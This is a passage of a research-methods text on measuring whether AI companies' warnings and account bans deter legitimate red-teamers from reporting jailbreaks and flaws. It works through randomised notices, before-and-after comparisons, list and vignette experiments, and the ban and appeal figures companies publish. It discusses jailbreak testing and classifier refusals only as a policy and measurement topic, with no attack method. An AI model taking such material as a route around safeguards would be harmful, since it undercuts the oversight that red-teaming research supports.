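Counting reports also helps to separate legitimate activity from misuse. Suppose jailbreak attempts fall from 10,000 a month to 8,000 after a warning. If testers made only 1,000 of the 10,000, the whole fall could be due to misusers giving up, which is what the company wanted. Few misusers tell a company what they found, so a fall in valid reports is much harder to explain by misusers giving up. To study attempts as well, researchers could enrol testers before the warning goes out, record what each plans to test, and count only the attempts that match a plan.

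Refused prompts can look like deterrence in these figures when a company introduces a stricter classifier along with its warning. Suppose 40 of 1,000 testers would normally report a flaw, and the classifier alone would cut that to 32 by refusing the prompts that expose flaws. If 30 testers report after both changes, fear accounts for two of the ten missing reports and the classifier for the other eight.

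Researchers can avoid this mistake by keeping the classifier the same for everyone and recording every refusal. They would also need the company's records of any hidden limits, because testers can't report blocks they never noticed.

### Randomised notices

The most reliable design is an experiment in which the company shows each tester one of two notices, chosen at random. Both say that staff may review conversations, and the second adds that testers can lose their accounts for violations. Because the assignment is random, the testers who see the first notice show how the others would have behaved without that warning.

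Suppose 4% of testers report a flaw after the plain notice, and the company wants to be able to detect a fall to 3%. Researchers usually ask for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size if it is real. They also usually set significance at 5%, which means a 5% chance of a false alarm if the warning has no effect. These two choices supply the numbers 0.84 and 1.96 in the formula for the size of each group:

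n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ at 0.04 and p₂ at 0.03, this gives about 5,300 people per group. Roughly 212 people in the first group and 159 in the second would report a flaw. Detecting a fall to 2% would take about 1,100 people per group, while detecting a fall to 3.5% would take about 22,600.

Few companies could identify 10,600 testers, but a company could instead randomise the notice among all its users. If 0.04% of users normally report a flaw and the notice cuts that to 0.03%, the company needs about 550,000 people per group, which is a tiny share of ChatGPT's users. But most of the users who report a flaw would have come across it by accident, so the result might not apply to red-teamers.

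The biggest threat to this design is spillover, because testers talk to each other. If 30% of the plain-notice group see a screenshot of the warning and react as if they had received it, that group's reporting rate drops to 3.7%. The measured effect shrinks from 1 percentage point to 0.7, and the company needs about 10,400 people per group to detect it.

The company could prevent most spillover by showing everyone in a lab or online community the same notice. But colleagues tend to behave alike, so each extra one adds less information. The standard correction, which *What Catches the Eye?* (2026) applies to repeated answers from the same person, multiplies the required sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people in each lab and ρ is how strongly their behaviour is correlated. With 20 people per lab and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, which brings the sample to about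 10,300 people per group. Tolerating the spillover would require nearly as many people, but this design measures the full effect.

A new model released halfway through the study distorts the results less in this design than in the others, because both groups get it on the same day. Researchers can also manage displacement by asking both groups where else they sent reports. The design can't measure the effect on people who left after an earlier wave of bans, since they no longer see any notice.

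OpenAI tells users that misuse of its complaints process, "such as submitting manifestly unfounded notices", may lead to action against them. Someone who isn't sure that a strange answer counts as a flaw might therefore decide not to report it. OpenAI could test this by showing the warning to a random half of the people who open its reporting form and comparing how many in each half finish. If 60% finish without the warning, detecting a fall to 55% would take only about 1,500 people per group.

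### Comparing companies before and after

If no company will run an experiment, outsiders can wait for one to tighten its enforcement, then compare it with others using a method called difference in differences.

| Reports per 1,000 testers | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcing company | 20 | 14 | −6 |
| Other companies | 18 | 17 | −1 |

The estimated effect is −6 − (−1), or −5 reports per 1,000 testers. The fall of 1 at the other companies represents whatever affected everybody, such as university holidays. The method assumes that without the warning, reports to the enforcing company would also have fallen by 1 per 1,000 testers. Researchers can check whether the two reporting rates moved together in earlier months, though that doesn't guarantee they would have continued to do so.

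The results depend heavily on which companies researchers compare. In their study of Hong Kong, Wang and Mayer chose Taipei and Tokyo partly because they were nearby and used a similar mix of languages on Twitter, then added New York as a city of similar size with a very different culture. Researchers studying AI companies could likewise choose one rival with similar testers and one with quite different customers. If reports to the enforcing company fall further than reports to either rival, a peculiarity of one rival is unlikely to explain the difference.

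Displacement inflates the estimate because the comparison companies gain some of the reports the enforcing company loses. Suppose reports to the others would have fallen from 18 to 16 per 1,000, but frightened testers brought them one extra report per 1,000. The enforcing company should then have fallen from 20 to 18, so the warning reduced its reports by 4, not 5. If the companies have equally many testers, one of those 4 reports went elsewhere, and the true loss is 3.

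Model changes make deterrence just as hard to measure. If the enforcing company releases a safer model in the same month, there are fewer flaws to report. A fixed team could run the same tests on the old and new models. If it finds 15% fewer flaws in the new one, that difference is enough to explain a fall from 20 reports to 17 without any deterrence.

The estimate is also subject to chance. With 10,000 testers at each company and reports that arrive independently, the 95% interval around −5 runs from about −10 to 0. Doubling the number of testers narrows it to between −9 and −1. Adding testers can't solve the deeper problem that only one company changed its policy, so the estimated effect of the warning includes the effects of anything else that happened to that company that month.

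The Codex bans of autumn 2026 are a possible natural experiment, but Anthropic is a poor comparison because it was blocking similar work at the time. An accident that affected accounts haphazardly would be better. A reply in the OpenAI forum thread *Banned for no reason, terrible support* mentions a mass suspension on 5 July 2026 that OpenAI had reported as resolved. If a technical fault hit accounts more or less at random, researchers could compare the suspended users' later behaviour with that of similar users who weren't suspended. OpenAI would first have to disclose how those accounts came to be suspended.

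### A list that hides the answer

Company records can't show a test that somebody decided not to run, so researchers have to ask people. Some won't admit that they dropped a test, perhaps because it would reveal that they had planned to break a company's rules. In a list experiment, they say only how many statements on a list are true of them, not which ones.

Researchers split 1,000 testers at random into two groups of 500. The first group sees four harmless statements:

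1. I have paid for two chatbots in the same month.
2. I have been to a security conference.
3. I have published code online.
4. I have changed jobs in the past two years.

The second group sees the same four statements and a fifth: "I have dropped a test of an AI model because I feared losing my account." Everyone reports only how many statements are true. If the average is 1.90 in the first group and 2.15 in the second, the difference of 0.25 implies that 25% of testers have dropped a test for this reason.

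With a standard deviation of 1 in each group, the standard error is √(1/500 + 1/500), or 0.063. The 95% interval is therefore about 13% to 37%. If 1,000 people had answered a direct question and 25% had said yes, the interval would be 22% to 28%.

In *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) calculated that a list experiment typically has about 14 times the variance of a direct question. They also compared 30 years of list experiments with direct questions on the same subjects and found that reluctance to tell the truth usually shifted the result by less than 10 points. With 1,000 respondents, a list experiment is more accurate than a direct question only if that shift exceeds 5.6 points, according to the corrected figure in *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*.

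Whether testers would lie that much depends on who is asking. Blair and colleagues argue that people distort their answers only when they have in mind someone who could learn the answer, prefers a particular one, and could punish them for giving another. A survey on Anthropic's website could easily meet those conditions. An anonymous university survey might not, in which case a direct question would be better.

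If researchers need a list, they can give each person two lists of different harmless statements and add the sensitive statement to only one. This roughly halves the variance, which would narrow the interval in the example to 16–34%.

*Understanding Labor Market Discrimination Against Transgender People* (2022) sets out the method's three assumptions. The split must be random, the extra statement mustn't change how people answer the others, and people must count it truthfully, which the list alone can't confirm. *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence* (2013) recommends asking the direct question too, which lets researchers test the assumptions.

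Those tests are worth running. An and Liu (2020), in *Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions*, checked five published articles that used list experiments and found that the basic assumptions failed in most of the applications. Plain carelessness is enough to cause trouble. If a share p of people in both groups pick a number at random, the measured share becomes

measured = true + p × (1 − 2 × true) / 2

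If 10% of testers answer carelessly, a measured 25% means a true 22%. If 20% do, it means 19%.

People may also differ in which answer they find embarrassing, a problem that *When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups* (2024) examines. A professional red-teamer may be ashamed of having backed down, while a safe-harbour campaigner may be eager to report it.

Even a perfect list experiment would measure only how common avoidance is, while the main question is how a warning changes it. Comparing warned testers with others would take a very large sample. Blair and colleagues show that with 2,000 respondents, two groups have to differ by more than 20 percentage points for a list experiment to have 80% power to detect the difference. The fifth statement also doesn't distinguish abandoned tests from displaced ones, since someone who dropped a test of Claude and ran it on Llama could truthfully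 count the statement. Adding "and did not run it on any other model" would fix that.

### Imagined terms

A vignette experiment asks people what they would do in an invented situation and randomly varies its details. Here each tester reads a short description of a company and says whether they would report a jailbreak to it. The description varies the risk of a ban (1% or 10%), whether there is an appeal, and whether the company promises a safe harbour. Suppose these shares say they would report:

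| What the company offers | 1% risk of a ban | 10% risk of a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60% | 30% |
| Appeal only | 66% | 42% |
| Safe harbour only | 70% | 50% |
| Both | 74% | 64% |

On average, the higher risk of a ban lowers reporting by 21 points, an appeal raises it by 9 and a safe harbour raises it by 15. The safe harbour adds 9 points when bans are rare and 21 when they are common, so a company that bans a lot of people would gain most from offering one.

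If each tester reads one description, detecting an average effect of 10 points takes about 780 people. Detecting a 10-point difference between two effects, such as the 9 and 21 above, takes about 3,100. *What Catches the Eye?* gives the same rule of thumb, that such interactions need about four times the sample. *Analysis and sample-size determination for 2^K audit experiments with binary response* (2025) reports that, in research on racial discrimination in access to justice, a sample of 1,152 was enough to detect two average effects and their interaction if they were as large as those already observed.

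This is the only design of the four that can separate the effects of bans, appeals and safe harbours without waiting for a company to change them. Blocks and model changes also can't affect the results, because nobody uses a model. Its main weakness is that it assumes people would do what they say.

Kmetty and Stefkovics (2025), in *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment*, tested that assumption in Hungary. They asked people how willing they would be to donate their social media data to research, then invited the same people to do so nine months later. Of the 769 they could follow, 62% consented and 21% donated. Willingness in the survey was only moderately related to donating (0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1). Stated willingness also depended more on attitudes, and actual donation more on things like demographics. In a survey of testers, the apparent effect of a safe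 harbour could likewise come from people's opinions of AI companies.

*Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) found more encouraging results when it compared survey choices about immigrants with real votes. When respondents judged two immigrants side by side, the estimated effects came within 2 percentage points of the real ones on average. A survey could likewise ask testers to choose between two companies, with "I wouldn't report to either" as a third option.

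Reporting a jailbreak is probably closer to the Hungarian case, since it takes effort and carries a personal risk, and intentions tend to predict behaviour less well when the risk is high. To check this, researchers could copy the Hungarian design by inviting the same people, some months after the survey, to test a model with a few planted flaws and seeing who reports them.

### Finding people who never began

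To include people whom the warning stopped at the start, researchers need a list drawn up before anyone on it decided whether to test.

A university course in AI security would be a good setting for measuring deterrence. Suppose 1,000 students are about to choose projects, and a random half get a summary of a company's enforcement rules with their assignment.

| | Plain assignment | With enforcement rules |
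|---|---|---|
| Students | 500 | 500 |
| Begin testing a commercial model | 150 | 100 |
| Report a flaw | 30 | 20 |

A survey of only the students who began would show no effect, because in both groups 20% of them report a flaw. Among all students, reporting falls by a third, from 6% to 4%. With 500 students per group, the drop in the number who begin is too large to attribute to chance, but the drop in reports is not. Confirming the drop in reports would take about 1,900 students per group, so several universities would have to take part.

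Researchers could also recruit from lists of people who attended a hacker conference, contributed to open-source testing tools, or opened a reporting form but didn't finish it. They can ask these people whether they considered running a test, whether they started it, and why they stopped. The possible reasons offered should include lack of time, money and interest as well as fear of a ban.

The survey invitation shouldn't mention fear. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *How We Express Ourselves Freely*, surveyed users of Weibo, a Chinese social media site, and began by explaining self-censorship and asking whether people had practised it. About 90% of the Weibo users who answered said they had. The survey is informative about motives, since 61% of respondents said they did it to avoid suspension. But it spread through social media among people eager to complain about censorship, so the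 90% can't be generalized to all Weibo users. An invitation to a survey on "AI bans and research" would likewise attract people eager to complain.

### What companies would have to publish

Outsiders need five sets of figures to run these studies or check a company's own:

- **Flags**, by classifier and model, with the number that staff later dismissed.
- **Bans**, by reason and month, with warnings counted separately.
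- **Appeals**, with the typical time to a decision.
- **Reversals**, by the reason for the original ban.
- **Flaw reports received**, with the share that were valid, the share that got an answer and the number of reporters whom the company sanctioned within 90 days.

They would also need the number of active users and the dates of changes to models and classifiers. The number of reporters who were penalized may be the most valuable figure, since a nervous tester could use it to judge whether reporting is safe.

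Anthropic publishes worldwide totals for three of the five: bans, appeals and reversals. The table combines its current figures with earlier ones, including those in Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025).

| Period | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
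| January–June 2026 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The jump in 2026 could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, that its reviewers became more lenient, or that it reversed a batch of bans that had nothing to do with safety. Outsiders can't tell without knowing the reasons for the bans. Anthropic already separates its child-safety reports by how it found the material. In the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from matching known files and 2,018 from a classifier. It could presumably publish a similar breakdown for bans.

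OpenAI publishes less. Its headline figures cover government requests and child safety, but not worldwide totals for bans, appeals or reversals. Its reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, do cover complaints and suspensions in Europe. But OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company includes warnings in its suspension figures and counts each action separately when it takes several over one piece of content, so the total could be far from the number of suspended users. The letter also cautions against comparing services or periods, which difference in differences requires.

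Anthropic also files a European report, the *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). It covers only some features of the Claude website and app, and Anthropic says the official template doesn't always suit the service.

The missing response rates matter because unanswered reports can discourage people from reporting, just as fear can. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes a September 2025 test in which researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl and reported harmful ChatGPT answers through OpenAI's form for European users. If a company stopped answering reports in the same month it began issuing warnings, a before-and-after study would wrongly attribute the effects of both changes to the warnings.

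Totals also can't show whether a ban was right. To judge that, someone outside the company has to see the conversation. Such reviews have been difficult on social media. The Appeals Centre, a European body that settles disputes between users and platforms, says in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that in the vast majority of account suspensions, platforms are unable or unwilling to supply the content it needs for an independent review.

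European law may soon give researchers another way to get the data. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, making it the first AI chatbot under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). From January 2027 vetted researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks and whether its safeguards are adequate (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). A study of whether enforcement silences legitimate users could plausibly qualify. However, the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, and it is not yet settled how far the duties extend to ordinary chats, where most red-teaming takes place.

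### Watching people who fear being watched

Each of these studies collects information about people who may be avoiding AI companies because they dislike being observed. Consent is the first difficulty, because people who agree to be observed know they are being observed, as in the browsing study by Lut and colleagues. A notice experiment is easier, since the company already monitors both groups and only the wording of the notice differs. Researchers could ask people to join a study of how reporting works, say that some wording will vary, and explain the details afterwards. Both notices have to be true, because threatening testers with bans that the company never imposes would be deceptive and could frighten them long after the study ended.

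Showing people a warning that deters reporting does harm. In the first example, 5,300 people see the warning and reporting falls by one percentage point, so 53 people who would have reported a flaw don't. One of those flaws might be serious. It would be less harmful to give everyone the company's existing warning and show a random half an additional promise that a good-faith report won't count against their account. This answers a slightly different question, how much reassurance helps, but it can only add reports. The company must then keep the promise for everyone, including the half who never saw it.

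To find out whether testers reported flaws elsewhere, researchers can send each group a link to an anonymous form that identifies respondents only by their group, A or B. This is enough to compare the groups, and neither the company nor a court could use the answers to identify a tester. An outside body should run the form and withhold any count below about ten, because a single report of an unusual flaw could reveal who made it.

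The researchers may also be at risk. Chen and colleagues lost their first survey platform after two days because it judged the questions politically sensitive, and Weibo suspended two team members who had shared the link. AI companies differ from Chinese censors, but a team that depends on Claude for its other work might reasonably want a written promise from Anthropic before recruiting banned users.

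The most frightened people will probably refuse to take part however careful the design is. Researchers can at least show how much those refusals could change the result. Suppose 20% of the people they invite refuse, and 25% of the rest say they have dropped a test out of fear. The true share among everyone invited would be 20% if none of those who refused had dropped a test out of fear, and 40% if all of them had.
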